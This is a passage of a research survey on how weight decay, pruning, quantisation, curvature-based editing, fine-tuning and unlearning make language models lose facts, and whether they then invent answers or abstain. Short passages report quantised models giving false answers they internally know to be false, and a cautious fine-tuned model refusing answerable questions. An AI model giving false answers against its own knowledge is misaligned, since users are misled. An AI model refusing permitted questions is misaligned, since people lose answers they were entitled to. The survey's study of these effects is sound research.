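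Forgetting may partly explain why models trained with more weight decay adapt more easily. These models had a smaller gap between their loss on training text and on unseen text, so they had kept less that was specific to the training text. Simple classifiers could also identify the topic or mood of a text more easily from the models' internal signals. Han and colleagues offer both findings as possible reasons for the easier adaptation, but they haven't shown that either one causes it. The benefit comes from decay during the original training. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), changing decay during fine-tuning had only a minimal and noisy effect on loss.

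How much decay is worthwhile also depends on how often the training text repeats. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes experiments on ordinary language models with a billion weights. Decay brought no benefit when a model was trained once on 96 billion different tokens. When a model was trained 96 times on the same 1 billion tokens, removing decay made its predictions on unseen text and its test results much worse. Repetition gives a model more opportunity to memorise the text, and decay evidently limits this.

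### The missing test

None of these studies measured whether decay makes a model's statements more or less true. Han and colleagues didn't test closed-book recall of rare facts, calibration or hallucination, and a model could average higher on twelve tasks while doing worse on any of these three. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains otherwise identical language models with different amounts of weight decay and compares them on these measures.

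The existing results allow only a guess. If decay weakens a stored birthday until the model falls back on general statistics, the model should become unsure of the date, and that uncertainty could be used as a signal to abstain. The film review results suggest this, since confidence in rare tokens fell much more than accuracy did. Interference from new facts could be worse, because it can push the model towards a particular wrong date. But decay and interference always act together in practice, and an unsure model may still name a date if its later training rewarded guessing.

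Invented biographies like those Zucchet and colleagues used would suit such an experiment. Researchers could control how often and when each birthday appears, vary only the weight decay, and count right dates, wrong dates and abstentions separately. They would also need a model trained without weight decay, to see how many birthdays it would forget anyway.

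## Which abilities are lost when weights are pruned or edited out?

Weight decay shrinks everything that a model has stored, and only further training restores what is useful. A developer can instead delete chosen parts of a finished model's weights. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested removing some of a model's knowledge and keeping what he calls its "cognitive core". Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, developed a method for editing weights, and their paper *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes Karpathy's idea in explaining it. Their edit removes most of a model's ability to recite memorized text and leaves logical reasoning almost intact, but it also removes facts and damages arithmetic.

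### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The training loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. Training moves downhill and ends in a valley, from which the ground rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Curvature measures how sharply it rises. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}h\epsilon^2$.

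The loss on a single memorised passage rises steeply in some directions, because a small change to the right weights is enough to stop the model reciting the passage. Those directions look much flatter when the loss is averaged over many examples. Suppose a step in one direction raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 examples, so the average also rises by 0.1. A step of the same size in another direction raises the loss by 5 on one memorised passage and doesn't change it on the other 999, so the average rises by only 0.005. Averaged over all the examples, the second direction looks twenty times flatter than the first.

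Merullo and colleagues checked this in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. At the input to one late layer, memorised passages produced signals about 23% stronger than ordinary text in the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text produced signals 26% stronger in the most curved tenth.

### How the edit works

Calculating the curvature for every pair of weights in a large model is impossible in practice, so the researchers use an approximation called K-FAC. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix $W$, they record the signals that enter it and the gradients at its output, and find the patterns that recur in each. Pairing an output pattern $u_i$ with an input pattern $v_j$ gives one direction in which the matrix can change. Its curvature is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the average squared strengths of the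 two patterns. The matrix itself is a sum over all these directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the amount of $W$ that lies in each direction. The edit keeps enough of the most curved directions to account for 60% of the total curvature, and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. The edit therefore deletes combinations of many weights, rather than individual weights as pruning does.

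The researchers edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They used some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to cut, but they didn't need a list of passages to forget.

### What the edited model could still do

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised web passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, the unlearning method from the TinyMem experiments, did almost as well on the web passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations, probably because BalancedSubnet learns to suppress particular examples.

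The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, went up from 19.0 to 22.8. Its effect on other abilities varied a great deal:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

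TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, gives the clearest comparison between open-book and closed-book answering. Without a source, the model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% after editing. With the relevant Wikipedia page, it fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The edited model could still repeat an answer it read on the page, but it had lost some of the answers stored in its weights.

The damage to facts was uneven. Across 26 kinds of relation, accuracy changed by a few points at most on those that seem to be common in training text, such as a country's largest city. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model. This fits the theory, since few training examples would use the weights that link one company to one executive. The ordering by frequency is approximate, though, because the researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model with different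 training data, and because it ranks kinds of relation rather than individual facts.

The loss in mathematics can be narrow. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out in the same words that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160. The original then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260, while the edited model got 220. In a larger set of reasoning tests, scores fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false logic.

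In the printed example of better logic, the edited model gave the right final answer but wrongly judged "False or not (True)" to be true along the way. At least some of the improvement in the score may therefore be luck.

The arithmetic results also make it hard to say that the edit removes memory and keeps rules. Addition has a rule, and the grokking experiments showed that small networks can learn it. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate them with precise machinery that it rarely uses for other text. Either would lie in flat directions, and their experiments don't distinguish between them. Low curvature shows that few examples depend on a part of the network, but not that the part stores memories.

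### What replaces a lost passage

BalancedSubnet often made the model break down on memorised passages and write "measure measure measure" over and over, which a reader would notice at once. After the curvature edit, the model usually wrote fluent text that differed from the memorised passage. A smaller OLMo-2 model, with about 1 billion weights, originally continued the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four", with "Privet Drive". After the edit, it put the family in the village of Barnsley. The larger edited model completed a sentence about the northern and western borders of Bloomfield Township by saying that they form "the southern border of the township", which can't be true.

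These are a few printed samples, and the researchers didn't check how many of the replacements were false. They also gave the models text to continue, which leads to more invention than asking a question does. But the samples show that stopping a model from reciting text doesn't by itself make it abstain.

### The same edit makes an image model more accurate

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving random labels to 10% of the training images. The model learned most of these wrong labels. They then edited it in the same way:

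| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled training images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

In this experiment, forgetting made the model more reliable. A model trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on new images, so the edit undid a little under half of the damage. The edit helped because the memorised labels were wrong and the model had another way to get the right answer. It had learned what dogs look like from thousands of correctly labelled examples, and could use that once it had lost the memorised label that called one particular dog a teapot. A language model that loses the name of a company's chief executive has no similar fallback, because it can't work out the name from what it has learned about other executives.

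Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, worked out when such a cut helps, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers that have nothing to do with the right answer but help to tell one example from another. A linear model fitted to $n$ examples uses the barcode to reproduce wrong training labels. Deleting the barcode's weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new cases by

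$$\sigma^2\, \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the wrong labels add. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 200 barcode features, the gain is about a quarter of $\sigma^2$. If every label is right, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the deletion gains nothing.

A real edit can also do harm, because the barcode features aren't known in advance and have to be identified by how much they vary. In the example, each barcode feature has a variance of 1, and a true feature needs a variance above about 1.45 to stand out from them. Weaker true features get mixed up with the barcode, so the cut removes both. The researchers found that when few labels were wrong, any cut made predictions worse. When many were wrong, cutting some of the flat directions, but not all, worked best.

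Rare facts are probably like those weak but true features. Cutting the flat directions removes rare facts along with memorised errors, and whether this improves accuracy depends on how much of the removed material was false. In the image experiment, the edit may have removed some of the useful memories of rare images that Feldman's long-tail argument describes, but with one label in ten wrong, the benefit was larger than any such loss.

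The separation between memorised and general material isn't always clean either. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small image network with 10% wrong labels and calculated each layer's curvature exactly. Across the whole network, the cut separated wrong labels from right ones only when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images. When they included the mislabelled images, the separation largely disappeared, except in individual layers. A developer who doesn't know which training examples are mislabelled may therefore get worse results.

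They also found a case that resembles the late collapse in grokking experiments. A small transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It first learned to infer new rules, then got worse at this as it memorised the rules in its training set. Removing flat directions from one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block made performance worse.

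### Pruning and recitation

Ordinary pruning is simpler than the curvature edit, and its methods differ in how they score weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical strength of the signal that reaches it, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it deletes. Researchers often measure the signals for Wanda and SparseGPT on just 128 passages of text, so a weight needed only for a fact that these passages don't mention may easily get a low score.

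Pruning reduces recitation of training data. In *Pruning as a Defense* (2025), Gupta, Waghela and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to the Pythia models and tested them on 5,000 training sequences. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, recited 2.2% of the sequences before pruning and 1.4% after losing 35–45% of its weights across all layers. Pruning only the attention layers cut the share to 0.8%, but it raised perplexity from 7.4 to 10.8, while pruning all layers raised it to 8.2.

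These figures are rough. Two sets of measurements on the same unpruned model, which has 410 million weights, gave the share of recited sequences as about 1.5% and about 0.5%. Gupta and colleagues also judged the side effects only by perplexity, which is a poor guide to whether rare facts were lost.

### Fewer inventions in summaries

The best evidence that pruning can reduce hallucination comes from summarising. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) pruned half the weights of five language models with Wanda and SparseGPT and had the models summarise news articles, legal terms and medical trials. They counted anything in a summary that the source document didn't support as a hallucination, even if it was true. The pruned models scored significantly lower on automatic measures of hallucination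 risk in 284 of 300 comparisons.

Human judges then compared summaries by two of the models with summaries by their pruned versions, without knowing which was which. They looked at 100 documents for each model and could also find no difference:

| Which summary has more ... | Llama-2 7B: original | Llama-2 7B: pruned | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
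| Important omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The researchers chose the models that gained most and least on the automatic measures. The improvement for Llama-2 is large, while the difference of two documents for Mistral could easily be due to chance. Both pruned models left out more important information. A summary that contains less has fewer places for errors, so part of the gain may come from omissions.

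Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces models to rely on the document. At 50% pruning, summaries shared more words with their sources, and greater overlap generally went with lower measured risk. But in the Llama-2 models, overlap and risk both fell as the first 30% or so of the weights were removed, so copying can't explain the early drop in risk. The automatic measures also tend to favour copying, because a sentence taken from the document will agree with it.

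The explanation, if right, fits the curvature results, in which open-book answers survived much better than closed-book ones. Stored facts can do harm when a user wants only what is in the document. For example, when summarizing an article about a boxer, a model that has read about many boxers may add a birthplace that isn't in the article. Losing that knowledge would improve its summaries but make it less useful for answering questions about boxers.

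### Closed-book questions after compression

More recent work tests stored facts directly. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 methods of pruning and quantisation to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. The researchers tested the models on PopQA, which has closed-book questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. Mild compression, such as storing each weight in 4 bits or deleting 30% of the weights, made 22–35% of previously right answers wrong. The strongest compression made 85–99% of them wrong.

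Mild compression seemed to do little damage by the usual overall measures. If total accuracy barely changed while about a quarter of the right answers became wrong, the compressed models must have started to answer other questions correctly. Much of the change therefore looks like instability in answers that the model only just got right or only just missed, rather than facts being lost from the weights.

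Researchers disagree about whether compression hurts rare facts most. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hooker and colleagues as evidence that pruning and quantisation increase errors on underrepresented groups. *ACE-Compression* (2026) also found that models kept broad academic knowledge better than knowledge of rare facts. The gap was modest under quantisation and wider under pruning. But Wu and colleagues found the opposite on the PopQA question set. After they removed 5% of a model's layers, it lost 19% of its right answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about better-known subjects. The pattern was less consistent on another set of questions.

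One possible reason is that a model gets few obscure questions right to begin with, and these may be ones where the name hints at the answer, as a person's name can suggest a nationality. The model would still get these right after losing the fact, so comparing the share of right answers lost can make rare knowledge seem harder to lose than it is. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In absolute terms, the models remained most accurate on popular facts until they collapsed.

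### Answers that are demoted instead of erased

Multiple-choice questions are an easy test of a compressed model's abilities because they display the right answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured how much difference this makes. They deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B with the pruning method Wanda and asked it reading-comprehension questions in nine languages. They counted only questions that the original model could answer both freely and from a list of options. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but could no longer produce the answer itself for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

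The right answer was usually near the top of the model's predictions. In these cases its first token typically ranked third or fourth, so a model that always outputs the top-ranked token will miss it. Across all languages, pruning cut the share of right answers from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when the researchers let the model try ten times and counted a question as answered if any attempt was right, the share hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Showing the model one worked example cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. In smaller Qwen models, pruning also damaged the ability to pick the right option, so these models may actually have lost some answers.

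These questions were open-book, so the results reflect the ability to produce an answer more than the storage of facts. They also limit what one can conclude from the summarising results, because a pruned model may stay closer to a document and still fail to extract an answer from it, especially in a language it handles less well.

*Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) reports a similar gap between what models store and what they output. Quantised models still distinguished true from false statements internally, but misleading prompts easily led them to give false answers.

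### Inventions and abstentions counted together

Under simple scoring, a less precise answer can get the same mark as a made-up one or "I don't know". Wen and colleagues asked a model when the Azores were discovered, before and after pruning. The original model answered "Around 1427". The pruned one answered "the 15th century", which the researchers counted as a failure even though it agrees with the original answer.

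Nearly all of these studies count the answers that a model lost without recording whether it then abstained or invented an answer. Wu and colleagues come closest to showing which happened because they also measured confidence. They first rescaled each model's confidence to match how often the model was right. After mild or moderate compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5 would therefore still give roughly half of these wrong answers. Under the most severe compression, calibration often improved, but only because accuracy and confidence had both fallen nearly to zero.

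Pruning might also damage a model's ability to judge when to abstain. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, measures models' awareness of their own capabilities. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, pruning half the weights lowered this score from 52.5 to 13.2 with Wanda and to 30.0 with SparseGPT, whereas two methods of 4-bit quantisation gave scores of 50.0 and 56.3. These results suggest that pruning and quantisation could have quite different effects on whether a model abstains on factual questions, although the score doesn't test this.

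*Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) does separate invented answers from abstentions, but it studies a different kind of compression, which deletes parts of the model's working record of the prompt and leaves the original weights unchanged. This sometimes removes evidence the model needs to answer. Training a small set of added weights to recognise such cases cut the number of confident wrong answers from 232 to 7, without reducing the number of answerable questions the model got right. Nobody seems to have tried the same training on a model that has lost facts through pruning.

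## Do models make more false statements when new training overwrites old facts?

Pruning deletes facts without replacing them. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts, because learning new ones changes weights that the old ones depend on. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned on a company's product catalogue might start making mistakes about geography.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provided the first controlled evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They tested what a model knew by asking it each question repeatedly, with different sample questions in the prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if the model always got it right and "unknown" if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

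The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on questions it used to get right, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% during training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of fact that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Stopping training early or filtering out the unknown facts reduced the drop in accuracy.

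Gekhman and colleagues suspected that a model trained on unknown facts learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for, because the training rewards it for doing so. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model was right on 61.8% of the test questions it answered, compared with 38.8–43.0% for a model trained on the original answers. But this doesn't settle the cause, because the new labels also stopped the model from learning any new facts.

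### Forgetting begins as new facts are learned

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Their questions asked for the country a place is in, the capital of a country, the language of a work, or a work's country of origin. They trained the model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it knew that were not part of this training.

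Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at around 96%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, learning the new facts lowered accuracy by 11–12 points.

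Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had recalled less reliably. On facts that the small model had gotten right with some prompts but not others, it fell from about 64% to 43%. Many of these facts probably appear rarely in text, though the researchers sorted facts by how reliably the model recalled them, not by how common they were.

Leaving out new facts didn't prevent all forgetting, either. At first, the small model recalled about 16% of its most weakly known facts. Training on highly known facts alone cut this to 4–5%, while training on the mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easy recall may make harder-to-retrieve facts even less accessible.

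### Habit, lack of space or interference

Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible causes. If the model learns a habit of answering without a basis, training on unknown facts should do similar harm whatever the facts are about. If its memory is full, each new fact should push out an old one, so the harm should depend on how many facts it learns. If similar facts interfere with each other, the harm should be greatest when the new names resemble old ones.

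To separate these, the researchers invented between 1,000 and a million places and assigned each one a real country. In one version, they built the names from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both versions. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by 0–4 points, even with a million places. Replacing the countries with invented names or random codes made almost no difference.

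They also made names in between by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal signals for each kind of name were to its signals for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
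|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that interference caused most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about what happens when memory is full. Recording which of about 200 countries a place is in takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need less than 8 million bits. The model could hold about 3 billion bits at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, although its original training had already used an unknown share.

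A habit of guessing is harder to rule out entirely, because a model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name but not about codes. That would still leave unexplained why it guesses about places it knows.

### How a fact about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

The researchers explain the interference with a simplified memory, similar to the keys and values in feed-forward layers. Each place has a key $k$, each country has a direction $u$, and the score of country $y$ for place $x$ is $u_y^{\top} W k_x$, where $W$ is the stored memory. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country $y$ for Milan by

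$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the country directions weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets denote overlap. The part before the multiplication sign is the push towards country $y$. The part after it is the share of that push that also applies to Milan, which depends on how similarly the model represents the two names.

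Suppose that the model scores Italy 2 points higher than Greece as Milan's location, and that each step narrows the gap by 0.1 times the overlap. The model would place Milan in Greece after 29 steps if the overlap were 0.7, and after about 400 if it were 0.05.

In practice, the new places are in many countries, so the pushes partly cancel. What remains grows with the square root of $S$, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new places:

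$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, $d$ is the length of the keys, and $g$ is a function that falls as its input grows. The formula predicts more forgetting when there are more new facts, when their names are more similar to old ones, and when the right answer had a smaller lead. All three predictions match the experiments.

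The formula makes the wrong prediction, though, when the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers then give an $S$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do more harm, but they lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the name-like places lowered it by about 10. The similarity scores may include something common to all names that has little effect on recall. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

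### Holding predictions steady

The most effective remedy that let the model learn the new facts was self-distillation, which uses an earlier version of a model as its own teacher. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on the whole mixture with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

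$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions match. If the copy assigns most of the probability for Bergadena's location to Italy and Spain, the model can still learn to rank Greece first, but the KL term penalizes it for ruling out the other two. Limiting the penalty to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked just as well, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

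The table gives the results at the end of training. For methods with an adjustable setting, it shows the best one:

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Extra penalty on weights important for known facts (EWC) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
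| Training a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2. Weight decay barely helped even at a strength of 50, far above the usual settings, and a strength of 100 ruined the training. Such penalties limit the size of the weights or of their changes, but a small change can still do a lot of harm if it makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

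Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This suits a developer who only wants to teach a model a format or style. How well it works in larger models is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues' detailed results for the small model show that training all the attention weights was restrictive enough, but they write that larger models required training only one attention matrix per layer.

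They also tried the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and model answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. At the end of ordinary fine-tuning, however, accuracy was only 2.6 points below the original model's, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

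### Erased facts and hidden ones

Zucchet and colleagues saw a much faster loss in a model trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its predictions about the earlier people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of earlier people later restored some of the lost facts but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

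The model's attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, and a simple feed-forward network with no attention layers behaved much the same way. The researchers concluded that new facts corrupt old ones stored in the feed-forward layers.

Other experiments suggest that many of the facts survive such a collapse. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 training steps.

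At several points during training, the researchers copied the model, retrained the copy briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copy from step 150 got nearly all of them right, and the copy from the end of training got 96%. The retraining couldn't have taught the model these answers, so it must still have had them stored.

A developer who no longer has the old data can't restore access this way. Zheng and colleagues found that leaving the model's bottom layers unchanged raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best other method they tested reached 22%. Even at 44%, the model still can't retrieve most of the surviving facts.

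A model can also regain access to old facts without further training on old data, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Suppose a model has been trained on one group of people who all work in Europe and another who all work in Asia, and is then trained only on new people who work in Asia. In an experiment with this structure, recall of the "European" group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. Recall of the "Asian" group hardly fell during the collapse.

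They traced this to two kinds of change. At first, the new facts all push the model towards Asian cities, and because names share features, the push affects its answers about everyone. This doesn't erase the differences between European workers. A simplified version of the model still ranked the right answer first among the European options for most of the lost facts.

As training continues, the model has to tell the new people apart, and the general push gets in the way. Transformers rescale their internal signals to a fixed size, so a large signal for "somewhere in Asia" leaves less room for the particular city. Training therefore undoes much of the push, but small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the lasting loss. When the new people's answers came, in effect, from both continents, there was a slow decline but no collapse.

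Hiding a fact can harm a user as much as erasing it. During the collapse, the model's predictions move towards answers that are common among the new facts, so the model is likely to place a European worker in Asia rather than become uncertain.

### How far the damage spreads

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning one type of fact damages a model's knowledge of other types. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. In each of four further runs, they replaced the questions about one type of fact with questions about people the model had never seen.

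Average accuracy on the affected type was 54% without the replacement and 25% with it. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 1.5 points, probably because the training still included familiar examples of them. Accuracy on questions about the real world fell from 20% to about 16%.

A few unfamiliar facts did little harm when the training also included familiar facts of the same type, but much more when they were the only examples of that type. A developer who checks only the overall share of new facts in a dataset could therefore miss a problem with one type of fact.

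Accuracy also fell more on questions that resembled the training questions in wording than on questions that resembled them in meaning. For example, if a model learned new facts through questions about whether someone's birth year is odd, a question about whether the year is even would use almost the same words but have a different meaning. Accuracy on such questions fell about two and a half times as much as on questions that asked the same thing in different words.

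Dang and colleagues found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the name in a question. This seems to conflict with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues reported. But Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on questions, while Zucchet and colleagues used a small model trained only on biographies. Attention can also change because its inputs from feed-forward layers have changed.

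Their remedy was to end training with familiar facts. When these made up the last 20% of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts. The same data in random order worked less well. The remedy helped even with types of fact missing from that last 20%, which again suggests that the model still stored many of the facts but had lost access to them.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

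Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By this definition, a model hallucinates if it used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece, but not if it invents a birthday for a chemist it never read about. Much of the research on fine-tuning uses the word this way, so its results cover correct answers that a model has lost and don't show whether it now invents more answers to questions it could never answer.

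Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a confident wrong prediction about a person who never appeared in training. Their model began making these predictions during its original training, when it started to learn about individuals. Before that, it had based its predictions about unfamiliar people on general statistics. The model was less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so its confidence still gave some indication of when it should abstain.

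Fine-tuning can make this kind of invention more common, even if the model forgets nothing. In *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), researchers split the answers in a fine-tuning dataset into single claims and tested which ones the original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could recall consistently. They then built three training sets with the same questions and the same 302 refusals, but with different shares of known claims in the answers. Afterwards, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

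| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model learned to refuse a wide range of questions only when the other answers it was trained on stayed within what it knew. This fits the habit explanation that Gekhman and colleagues proposed. Habit may therefore explain well why models invent answers to questions they could never answer, even if it is a poor explanation of why they lose old facts.

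Becker and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with their full method, which removes unknown claims from the training answers and replaces an answer with a refusal if too little is left. The biographies contained fewer supported claims with the full method than with ordinary fine-tuning (2,561 versus 5,061), but the drop in unsupported claims was much larger, from about 9,000 to about 2,000 (calculated from their percentages). Training the model on its own answers instead brought no improvement, and some of those answers were false.

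The cautious model also refused more questions that it should have answered. On a test that mixes real concepts with made-up ones, it refused about 27% of the questions that had an answer, compared with about 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. It correctly refused 66% of the questions about made-up concepts, up from 44%.

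## Does a model that has unlearned a subject admit that it does not know?

Unlearning removes facts from a model on purpose, while fine-tuning does so by accident. The developer could also decide what the model should say afterwards, but most methods don't specify this, so many models invent answers about the subject they have unlearned. Some models that say "I don't know" still have the answer stored.

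### What each method rewards

Most unlearning methods train the model to minimise a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on material the model should keep, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which shapes what the model outputs after the fact is removed.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If $p$ is the probability of the old answer, ordinary training minimises $-\ln p$ and gradient ascent minimises $\ln p$. This loss has no minimum, and cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.01% lowers it as much as cutting $p$ from 100% to 1%. The loss depends only on $p$, so it makes no difference to the loss whether the model replaces the old answer with a wrong birthday, a row of symbols or "I don't know".

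Eldan and Russinovich (2023) point out in *Who's Harry Potter?* that if a character in the text says "My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mostly teaches it to forget what "my name is" means.

A gentler version, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares $p$ with $p_0$, the probability that the original model gave the answer:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

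This loss approaches a floor of zero as $p$ falls. The setting $\beta$ determines how soon the push against the answer weakens. When $p$ has dropped to a hundredth of $p_0$, the push is at 2% of its initial strength if $\beta$ is 1, but still at 77% if $\beta$ is 0.1 (calculated from the formula). NPO doesn't specify a replacement answer either.

Scrambling methods change the model's internal signals instead. The best known is RMU, which minimises

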